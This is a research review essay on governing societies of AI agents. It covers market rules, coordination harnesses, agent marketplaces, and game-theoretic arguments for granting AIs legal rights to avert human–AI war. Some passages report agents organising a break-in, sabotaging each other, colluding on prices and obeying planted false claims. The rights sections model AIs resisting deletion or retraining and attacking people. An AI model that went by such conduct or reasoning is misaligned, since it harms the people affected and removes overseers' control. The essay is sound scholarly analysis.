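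*Distributional AGI Safety* adds more detailed market rules. It starts from the idea that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone, so safety tests of single agents could miss it. Several rules change agents' incentives. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee, and one that accepted a risky task would first put down a deposit.

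A small charge on every interaction would discourage agents from flooding a system with requests. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. At a hundredth of a cent per request, they would have paid $240, or about $2 per accepted job, while an agent that sent only a few requests would have paid almost nothing.

Other rules would limit what agents can do. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if the number of transactions suddenly jumped. Agents could access only the data and tools that their registered role required.

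Many of these proposals depend on reliable judges. An agent would lose its deposit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently, but Tomašev and colleagues note that others could manipulate an AI judge too. They also worry that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so customers might choose unsafe ones. They propose a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more, which assumes that customers will pay extra for a certified agent.

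### AgentCity's three branches

In AgentCity, agents make the working rules, software applies them, and people settle disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that no single party can secretly change. Agents debate proposals and rank them, and a vote is valid if at least 60 per cent take part. Software then checks the winning proposal against a constitution that only people can change.

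Every agent has a responsible owner, and owners lose money when their agents break the rules. The deposit deters cheating if

chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating

If an agent can gain 50 by cheating and has a one in four chance of being caught, its owner must stand to lose more than 200. Poor detection therefore requires large deposits, which could exclude owners with little money.

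Each agent has one vote regardless of its deposit, so an owner who can afford many deposits can gain votes by running many copies of an agent. AgentCity looks for voting blocs by checking which agents rank proposals alike. But copies of one model may produce similar rankings without colluding, and a bloc could avoid detection by varying its votes. Ruan and Zhang accept that small or occasional blocs may go undetected. They also assume that the four agents that run the registry, debates, inspections and drafting are trustworthy.

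The contracts may be the most promising part of the design, since binding contracts raised cooperation more than anything else added to Tewolde and colleagues' games. Ruan and Zhang plan to compare four versions of their economy, from one with no rules to the complete system, with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents and remove 20 reputable ones. They published their predictions before choosing the main model, so they have arguments for the design but no results from this experiment yet.

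### Why agents struggled to arrange a meeting

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that even honest agents can fail at simple joint tasks. The researchers asked a professor's agent to arrange meetings with the agents of up to seven students or teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its own principal's calendar, and they ran each setup ten times.

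When both agents ran on GPT-5.4, booking a meeting took 162 messages on average, because the agents kept thanking and acknowledging each other after they had agreed. When several students each wanted a separate meeting, the professor's agent usually gave out times in the order they asked. It then turned later students away when it could have moved earlier students to other times.

Group meetings failed instead because the agent could not combine replies from separate conversations. A professor's agent running Claude Opus 4.8 never managed to arrange a meeting with seven assistants when it handled each conversation separately, but it succeeded in nine runs out of ten when it could see all the conversations together. The model, the goal and the type of task were the same, so this is good evidence that what an agent knows about the others can determine whether they coordinate. Letting an agent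 see all its conversations seems a fairly simple remedy, although sharing everything between them led the agent to send people updates about meetings that did not involve them.

Dishonest participants made things worse. An agent that kept making excuses could block a group meeting because nobody had decided how many people had to attend. In another test, a student's or professor's agent passed on a false claim that one of the other side's commitments had been cancelled. Agents running GPT-5.4 acted on the claim in every run, compared with 20 to 30 per cent of runs in mixed pairs. The difference may have arisen partly because Chugh and colleagues had refined the attack against GPT-5.4.

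Their solution is a "social harness", software that manages an agent's dealings with others. It has five layers:

1. Signed identities show who sent a message and for whom.
2. A messaging system controls who may speak next, so agents don't reply to outdated messages.
3. A personal firewall checks whether a message is acceptable and whether its sender has the authority to make the request.
4. Shared norms settle matters such as how many people must agree and when to stop replying.
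5. Institutions keep records that nobody can secretly change, investigate complaints and withdraw access from offenders.

The first two layers mainly limit what agents can do. The next two help agents decide which messages to accept, and the last adds penalties. Chugh and colleagues report no tests of the harness. Checking every message and waiting for a turn would slow agents down, and nobody has measured by how much.

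### Seven principles and sixteen institutions

Törnberg proposes seven principles, based on research on human institutions, and illustrates them with science done by AI agents:

1. **Reciprocal contributions:** agents that use a shared resource should help provide it. Operators could earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others.
2. **Accountable authority:** editors should keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors should be able to appeal.
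3. **Separate functions:** one process should judge whether a result is sound, and another how much attention it deserves.
4. **Independent views:** reviewers should come from different operators and model families, and record their judgements before seeing anyone else's.
5. **Criticism and correction:** publication should be provisional, with rewards for replication and for finding errors.
6. **Human direction:** people should set the goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose their methods.
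7. **Adaptation:** people should compare rules experimentally and revise them when agents find ways around them.

The fourth principle mainly affects beliefs, because it stops reviewers from copying one another's mistakes. The first affects incentives, but Törnberg expects that rewarding reviews could encourage superficial ones. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that follows the first five principles, but reports no results from it.

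Ruan takes a broader approach based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must perform four functions. Dividing each function into the same four again gives sixteen institutions.

| Function | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Securing resources | Investment; production; enterprise; economic commitments |
| Pursuing collective goals | Administration; executive; legislature and parties; legitimate authority |
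| Holding members together | Allocation of interests; citizenship and enforcement; courts; basic norms |
| Preserving values | Education and culture; kinship and socialisation; moral community; ultimate values |

Ruan split these again into 64 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence of them in the network of services around OpenClaw, the program behind many Moltbook agents. At most 19 per cent were present. Technical infrastructure was the most developed, while political institutions and those that preserve values were the weakest.

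A checklist can reveal missing institutions without showing that their absence causes harm, since agents may not need kinship, for example. Ruan blames missing institutions for incidents such as Moltbook's data leak and the release of 1,184 malicious add-ons for agents, but better ordinary security might have prevented both. Ruan also concedes that Parsons's theory assumes societies tend to hold together, whereas deceptive agents would treat institutions as obstacles to get around.

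### What has been tested

Most of these devices remain proposals, and the best-tested ones come from small games.

| Device | Problem | Mainly changes | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier linked to an owner | Nobody to hold responsible | Beliefs; makes penalties possible | Partly built; effect on order untested |
| Reputation score | Unknown partners may cheat | Beliefs and incentives | Small gains in games |
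| Binding contract | Promises are not credible | Incentives | Large gains in games |
| Deposit or interaction fee | Cheating or flooding costs too little | Incentives | Argued for |
| Circuit breaker or separate currency | Crashes spread | Available actions | Argued for |
| Turn-taking in messages | Agents talk across one another | Available actions | Problem shown, remedy untested |
| Independent reviews | Agents copy errors | Beliefs | Built in MoltJournal, no results |
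| Human appeals panel | Unfair or captured decisions | Incentives | Argued for |

Experiments on teams of agents offer some evidence about whether structure helps in general. When Anthropic had agents build games together, assigning roles and a chief executive made little difference, and the games were poor in every case. The instructions were quite specific. Some named the teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, and others told agents to take assignments from the chief executive.

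The choice of model mattered much more than titles. In swarms of 80 agents, those running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively but completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs. Titles may have added little because they gave the chief executive nothing useful to offer, whereas the unappointed coordinator on OpenAI's message board had notes and a large budget.

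Anthropic's bug-finding experiment at first seems to show that agents benefit greatly from working together. In it, 45 agents shared a forum, where they looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21.

The swarm used about four times as much computation as the independent agents. It processed 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and found about 10 flaws per million. The independent agents processed 6.5 million tokens and found about 3 flaws per million. The swarm could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to search assigned parts of each project's core code. About half of the swarm's findings came from outside that core. When Anthropic counted only flaws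 in the core, the two methods were about equally efficient.

The freedom to choose where to look may explain much of the swarm's advantage. A fairer comparison would give independent agents the same freedom. Working together still had some value, because the agents built tools and specialised, and the two methods found only 12 flaws in common. The choice of model also mattered, since a swarm running Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

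### What happens in agent marketplaces

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents bought from the agents of restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order had value to a customer only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and the customer's agent tried to pay as little as possible for it.

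When the market showed each customer's agent the three best matches, the best models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit. These models did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' benefit by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Sonnet 4. All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

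A market could remove the advantage a business gets from replying first by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them in random order. This would work even if the judgement of the customer's agent did not improve, though a newer model might also compare offers more carefully.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without consulting the employees during negotiations. In two parallel trial markets, each person's agent was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was selling it, and the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

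People did not seem to notice the disadvantage of having a weaker agent. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. A reputation system based on customers' ratings would therefore probably fail to identify the weaker agents, so somebody would have to compare the prices that different agents obtained.

### Rules written in advance and rules that emerge

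Tomašev and colleagues want people to design agent markets before those markets grow by accident, and Ruan thinks institutions are easiest to build while agent societies are still simple. Agents on OpenAI's message board improvised rules that helped them organise a break-in, which supports their concern.

The case for letting norms emerge is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Ruan and Zhang also note that research on shared resources suggests people comply better with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed on them. Their planned experiment should answer, among other questions, whether this holds for agents. AgentCity tries to combine the two approaches by letting agents write working rules within limits set by people.

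Emergent rules seem adequate when many solutions are equally good and outsiders are unaffected. For example, agents can agree on a name or a place to leave messages without a designer. But agents that profit from high prices have no reason to develop a norm that protects buyers, so someone else has to introduce it. Chugh and colleagues add that societies will mix models and software from different owners, so it is risky to assume that everyone will learn the same habits.

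Even well-designed rules can produce unexpected behaviour. Törnberg therefore wants researchers to run similar populations of agents under different rules, which is much harder with human societies. Such experiments could also help separate the effects of beliefs from those of incentives. Researchers could tell one group about a penalty that does not exist and impose a real penalty on another group without announcing it. Garra's pricing agents charged less after an unexplained deduction from their profits, which suggests that unannounced penalties can change behaviour.

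### Who writes the rules

AgentCity relies on the idea that if every agent serves an accountable owner, and most owners are reasonable, the whole society will serve people. The pricing experiments suggest this can fail, because three sellers' agents could serve their owners perfectly and still agree on a high price, at the buyers' expense. Human adjudicators could stop them, but only if the constitution protected buyers. AgentCity's funders write its constitution, and they may not be the people who are harmed.

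The equal-budget auction has a similar weakness, because it counts only people whose agents take part. Chugh and colleagues leave the choice of rules and penalties to future work. Törnberg argues that people must keep authority over the goals of agent societies, and that those with this authority must answer to everyone affected. Experiments can measure whether agents keep to their assigned goals, but Törnberg points out that they cannot determine whether those goals are legitimate.

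## Legal rights for AIs as a way to keep peace with humans

Most institutions proposed for AI agents assume that each agent has an owner who is responsible for it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AIs that pursue goals their owners did not choose and may not be able to change. They want the law to let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The purpose is to protect people from a war with the AIs, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the AIs are conscious.

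Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights for AIs of roughly human ability. They think people can control weaker AIs, including today's, without granting them anything. An AI that could defeat humanity at no risk to itself would have little reason to bargain.

### The argument and its game

The argument has five premises:

1. Some future AIs will have goals that conflict with people's, will anticipate what people are likely to do, and will have some chance of winning a fight.
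2. The law treats an AI as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it and take everything it earns.
3. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever it expects the other to do.
4. Trade can make lasting peace worth more to both sides than victory.
5. Large-scale trade needs promises that courts will enforce, so AIs need rights to contract, own property and sue.

If all five hold, granting these rights makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

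The third premise depends on the second. A company loses money by running an AI whose goals only partly match its own, so the company has good reason to replace that AI. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist. Since the police and courts would side with the company, the AI would be safe only if it disabled them as well as the company. "Attack" here means permanently stopping the other side from pursuing its goals, which people can do by shutting the AI down.

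Invented numbers show the problem, with people's payoff first in each cell:

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking yields a higher payoff than staying peaceful, whether the opponent is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so attacking is the better choice even for a side that trusts the other to stay peaceful. Threatening AIs with punishment does not help either, because punishment cannot make things worse for an AI that already expects to be deleted.

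A rule against deleting AIs would not be enough by itself. Suppose people obey the rule but still make an AI work for them, and the two sides have a total payoff of 4 to share. The AI must get more than 1, or it will fight. That leaves people with less than 3, so they would do better to leave the AI alone. But an AI that people leave alone does best by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein find that such a rule can keep the peace with some other payoffs, but only while people exploit the AI, so people would be less safe if they treated it more kindly.

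Trade differs because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, with each side valuing what it gets more than what it gives up. Suppose trade raises the value of mutual peace to 5:

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Keeping the peace is then worth 5p, and attacking is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Peace is at least as good as attacking when p ≥ 1/2. More generally, if mutual peace is worth T, with T above 4, the condition is

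p ≥ 1/(T − 3)

At T = 7, a one in four chance is enough, so more valuable trade keeps the peace even between sides that trust each other less.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual peace and mutual attack are both stable, and which one the two sides reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Those expectations made no difference in the first table. So the claim that order depends on belief holds here only after trade has changed the incentives.

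People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce a sale of computing time, and many such sales give both sides something to lose if they fight.

### How long trade has to last

In Salib and Goldstein's own version, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and each round of trade is worth 3. They calculate that 1,667 rounds of trade are worth more than an attack. If the players care less about later rounds, they say, it takes more rounds for trade to be worth more than an attack.

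That is not always true. If δ is the weight a side puts on the next round, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. A side that thinks trade has a one in a thousand chance of ending after each round values all future trade at 3,000, so it prefers to attack.

The model also assumes that an attacker loses everything it has earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep much of it, so past trade would do little to deter an attack. If only 100 rounds remain, trading through them is worth 300 and attacking is worth 5,000, however long the two sides have already traded.

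Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains would make the condition easier to meet. With gains of 50 per round, a δ of 0.99 is enough. Peace still depends on both sides expecting valuable trade to continue for a long time, which is harder if AIs are improving quickly.

Trade seems to promote peace among people, though the research is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace, and a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. A 1999 review they cite found only about two studies linking trade with peace for every one that found the opposite. None of this evidence involves a trading partner that can copy itself, as AIs can, or that might soon do every job better than the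 other side.

### What each side expects

A court that enforces contracts makes trade more valuable, and giving AIs access to it is also evidence of what people intend. Even a modest change in what an AI expects people to do can prevent a war. In the second table, an AI that thinks people have a 40 per cent chance of keeping the peace gets 2 on average from peace and 2.2 from attacking. At 60 per cent, it gets 3 from peace and 2.8 from attacking.

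Granting AIs rights is better evidence of people's peaceful intentions than a promise, because people give something up by doing it. People who control a weak AI could keep everything it produces, but if it has a right to contract, they have to share some of it. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein favour granting rights before AIs become dangerous. They argue that this would not be irreversible, because people would probably unite to override the rights if AIs did something frightening. But an AI has less reason to rely on rights that people can easily withdraw.

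The model treats all people as one player and all AIs as another. A real AI would have to guess what many companies and governments will do, and a single company that broke its contracts could make every other company look less trustworthy. AIs may not act as one either, since the agents that sabotaged one another over Anthropic's Python backend were copies of the same AI model.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein thinks AIs and humans could fight even if the AIs were only loosely organised, for example as guerrillas in a weak state. AIs could also become better organised over time. They might begin with strikes and jointly funded research, and later form police forces and collect taxes.

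Goldstein builds on Fearon's theory of why wars happen and argues that the causes it identifies would be unusually strong between people and AIs. The two sides could easily disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. Sudden gains in AI power could make an existing bargain no longer worth keeping. The two sides might also lack focal points, which are limits so obvious that each side expects the other to respect them. Human armies can agree to spare cities or stop at a border, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory.

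Legal rights address only some of the obstacles to peace between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs broad privacy rights, because hidden abilities make misjudgements more likely, and would not let them freely improve themselves. Goldstein also suggests capping AI progress, giving AIs physical territory so that both sides have borders to respect, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. In their joint paper, Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights, because contract rights can exist without them, as they do for foreign companies that can enforce contracts but cannot vote.

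### A much stronger AI

Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that could do every job better than people could still have reason to trade with them, because of comparative advantage. Hiring someone less capable can be worthwhile if your own time or equipment is more valuable elsewhere. Suppose an AI could maintain its own servers using 10 hours of scarce chip time. If it can instead pay a technician with a medicine that takes 1 hour of chip time to design, it saves 9 hours. This remains true however capable the AI becomes, provided that chips remain scarce and people don't need them to live.

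Legal rights for AIs fail to keep the peace if the scarce resource is something people need. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade, not that it is better than attacking. In the second table, suppose the AI grows stronger and its payoff for attacking peaceful people rises from 4 to 6. Attacking is then better for the AI than peace, which gives it 5, however much it trusts people. Salib and Goldstein count the loss of human workers as a disadvantage of war, but an AI that disempowered people without killing them might be able to force them to work.

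Their other reply is that it would be difficult for an AI to win with few losses. It would have to be nearly certain of victory and take the world's resources intact. People could make this harder with a "dead hand", a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Losing that production would hurt the AIs much more than it would hurt people.

These replies extend the range of AIs for which peace could work, but they don't cover an AI far stronger than everyone else. A reader commenting on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, an online introduction to Goldstein's paper, wrote that negotiating with humans "looks like a small part of the ants' survival problem". Goldstein's analysis also excludes such extreme differences in power.

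### Copies and control

Rights normally belong to an identifiable holder. If an AI makes a thousand copies of itself, it is unclear whether each copy can sue separately and whether all must honour a contract that one signed. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce, and they suggest that identical copies that can coordinate may count as one decision-maker.

But copies with different instructions can have different goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* proposes another solution, in which AIs would run a special kind of corporation that could hold property and bear liability. A court could then collect from the corporation without deciding how many AIs ran it. Someone would still have to stop the AIs from moving assets out of the court's reach.

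Another objection is that rights would weaken human control. An AI could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence, and a right to sue over deletion or retraining could make a faulty model harder to fix. Salib and Goldstein answer that AIs with rights would have something to lose, so fines could deter them. The law could also make these rights conditional on duties, such as reporting how the AIs use computing power.

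They argue further that rights are more likely to reduce danger than to increase it, because conflict is practically certain without them. The case for rights is much stronger for someone who shares that expectation. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance of a conflict in which people would lose half of everything they value. If rights cut that chance to 40 per cent but made AIs powerful enough to take 90 per cent, the expected loss would fall from 47.5 to 36 per cent. With the same possible losses, if the chance of conflict were only 10 per cent and rights cut it to 7, the expected loss would rise from 5 to 6.3 per cent.

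### Losing ground without a war

People could also lose most of their influence without anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs take over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to object.

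Property rights for AIs could speed this up. The income from an AI's work now goes to its human owners, but under Salib and Goldstein's proposal the AI would keep some of it. They expect people to share in the gains through trade, and think human work could take a larger share of the economy if AI makes most other things cheap. They also suggest limiting AI progress in some kinds of work that people still do better.

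Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, though. A person's work might be worth something to an AI but less than the land and energy needed to keep that person alive. People would then depend on property, taxes or charity. A government could tax AIs heavily enough to support everyone, but only if people still controlled the government.

Gradual losses could also bring back the risk of war. In the second table, both sides get 5 from peace. If AIs took so much of the gains that people got only 3.5 from peace, people would do better by attacking, which would get them 4. AIs that expected this would attack too. Trade can therefore keep the peace only if both sides continue to get enough from it.

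### How the law stands in 2026

In 2026, AI systems have no rights or duties of their own under American law, which treats them as property like other software.

Several US states have passed laws to stop courts or local governments from recognising AI as a legal person. Idaho barred personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah forbade government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that it acted autonomously.

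Such laws help keep people responsible for the agents they run, which is sensible while those agents mostly do what their owners ask. But they could later give an independent AI less reason to expect a fair bargain, by Salib and Goldstein's reasoning. They may also leave gaps, since the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law could let software control a company with no human members. That might give an AI many of a legal person's powers without making it one.

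### One ruler, rivals or an ecosystem

The rights proposal assumes a particular kind of future, in which neither people nor AIs can easily overpower the other. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), compares three possible futures using Aristotle's forms of government:

| Future | Who rules | If rulers serve everyone | If rulers serve themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton: one AI or its owner dominates | One | Monarchy | Tyranny |
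| Multipolar: a few powers compete | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem: many people and AIs depend on one another | Many | Polity | Mob rule |

In a singleton, nobody can resist the ruler, so cooperation depends on whether the ruler's goals include human welfare and very little on trust. In a multipolar world, competing powers would need treaties that each expects the others to keep, and Inoue thinks such cooperation is highly improbable when survival is at stake. Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful because they expect trade to make rivals depend on each other, which would move that world closer to an ecosystem.

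Inoue considers the ecosystem the most promising future. AIs would want to preserve a network they relied on, because its collapse would threaten their own goals. But an AI can want the network to survive and still leave others to maintain it, as in any commons. Inoue accepts that such an ecosystem could deplete its resources. AIs might also keep depending on one another after they stopped depending on people.

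The ecosystem idea goes back to a 2017 interview with the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa, who published an *Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* in 2025. Yamakawa and colleagues want people and AIs to live in a lasting mutual relationship. Their programme includes emergent machine ethics, which studies how AIs might develop norms by dealing with one another, instead of relying only on values that developers impose in advance.

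This assumes that AIs will learn to expect cooperation because they repeatedly need it. The agents on OpenAI's message board developed norms within days, but they used them while breaking into another company's systems. Norms that emerge among AIs may protect outsiders only if the AIs also need something from those outsiders.

### What competition would favour

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is much less optimistic about leaving AIs to adapt to one another. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that evolution needs only variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well those traits spread. AIs could meet all three conditions. Companies would copy the systems that brought them the most success, even if those systems deceived people or sought power.

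Hendrycks also doubts that the usual sources of cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity works when each side has something to offer, and AIs may eventually gain more from one another than from people. Selection could therefore produce AIs that correctly expect cooperation from other AIs but see no reason to cooperate with humans. Hendrycks recommends giving AIs safer motives and building institutions that reward cooperation.

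The AI researcher Beren Millidge has considered when competition might produce values that people would recognise. Human cooperation and fairness developed among competing individuals who met repeatedly and could rarely dominate everyone else. AIs under similar conditions might also find it worthwhile to treat one another fairly and come to expect the same in return. But AIs can copy themselves and may differ enormously in power, so their conditions may not be similar at all.

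Experiments with current models suggest that the effect of selection on cooperation depends heavily on the rules. Selection destroyed cooperation in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, but strengthened it in Tewolde and colleagues' games with binding contracts. This supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on contracts, although the agents in those games dealt only with other AIs.

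### A guard that nobody can overpower

Some proposals would prevent conflict by giving overwhelming force and a narrow job to one AI, or to many AIs with the same rules. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a superintelligence that would keep the peace on Earth and prevent the creation of rival superintelligences, the greatest threat to its power. Powerful states might demand exceptions before accepting it, such as permission for China to invade Taiwan.

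Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends this idea to space. Every probe sent to another star would have to carry a superintelligence that could overpower anyone in the new colony. This nightwatchman would stop the colony from seizing other people's resources, causing enormous suffering or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Any probe the colony sent out would have to carry one too.

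Distance is the main reason for the proposal. Suppose people in two galaxies agree to do each other favours, and one side cheats. The other might not find out for two million years, and would keep doing its share until then. Punishment would come too late to make promises credible, but a local nightwatchman could check that each side was keeping the agreement and enforce it immediately.

This scheme requires much less of ordinary AIs than trade or symbiosis does. Even if they disliked one another, they could expect cooperation because breaking the rules would be impossible. But everyone would have to trust the nightwatchmen, which would inspect factories and computing across each colony. A single fault could affect every colony if all the nightwatchmen shared one design, but using different designs would increase the chance that at least one was faulty.

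Forethought wants a long period of reflection before anyone settles the rules, because bad rules could be almost impossible to change. It suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had moved the galaxies too far apart for anyone in one to harm anyone in another. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their few rules.
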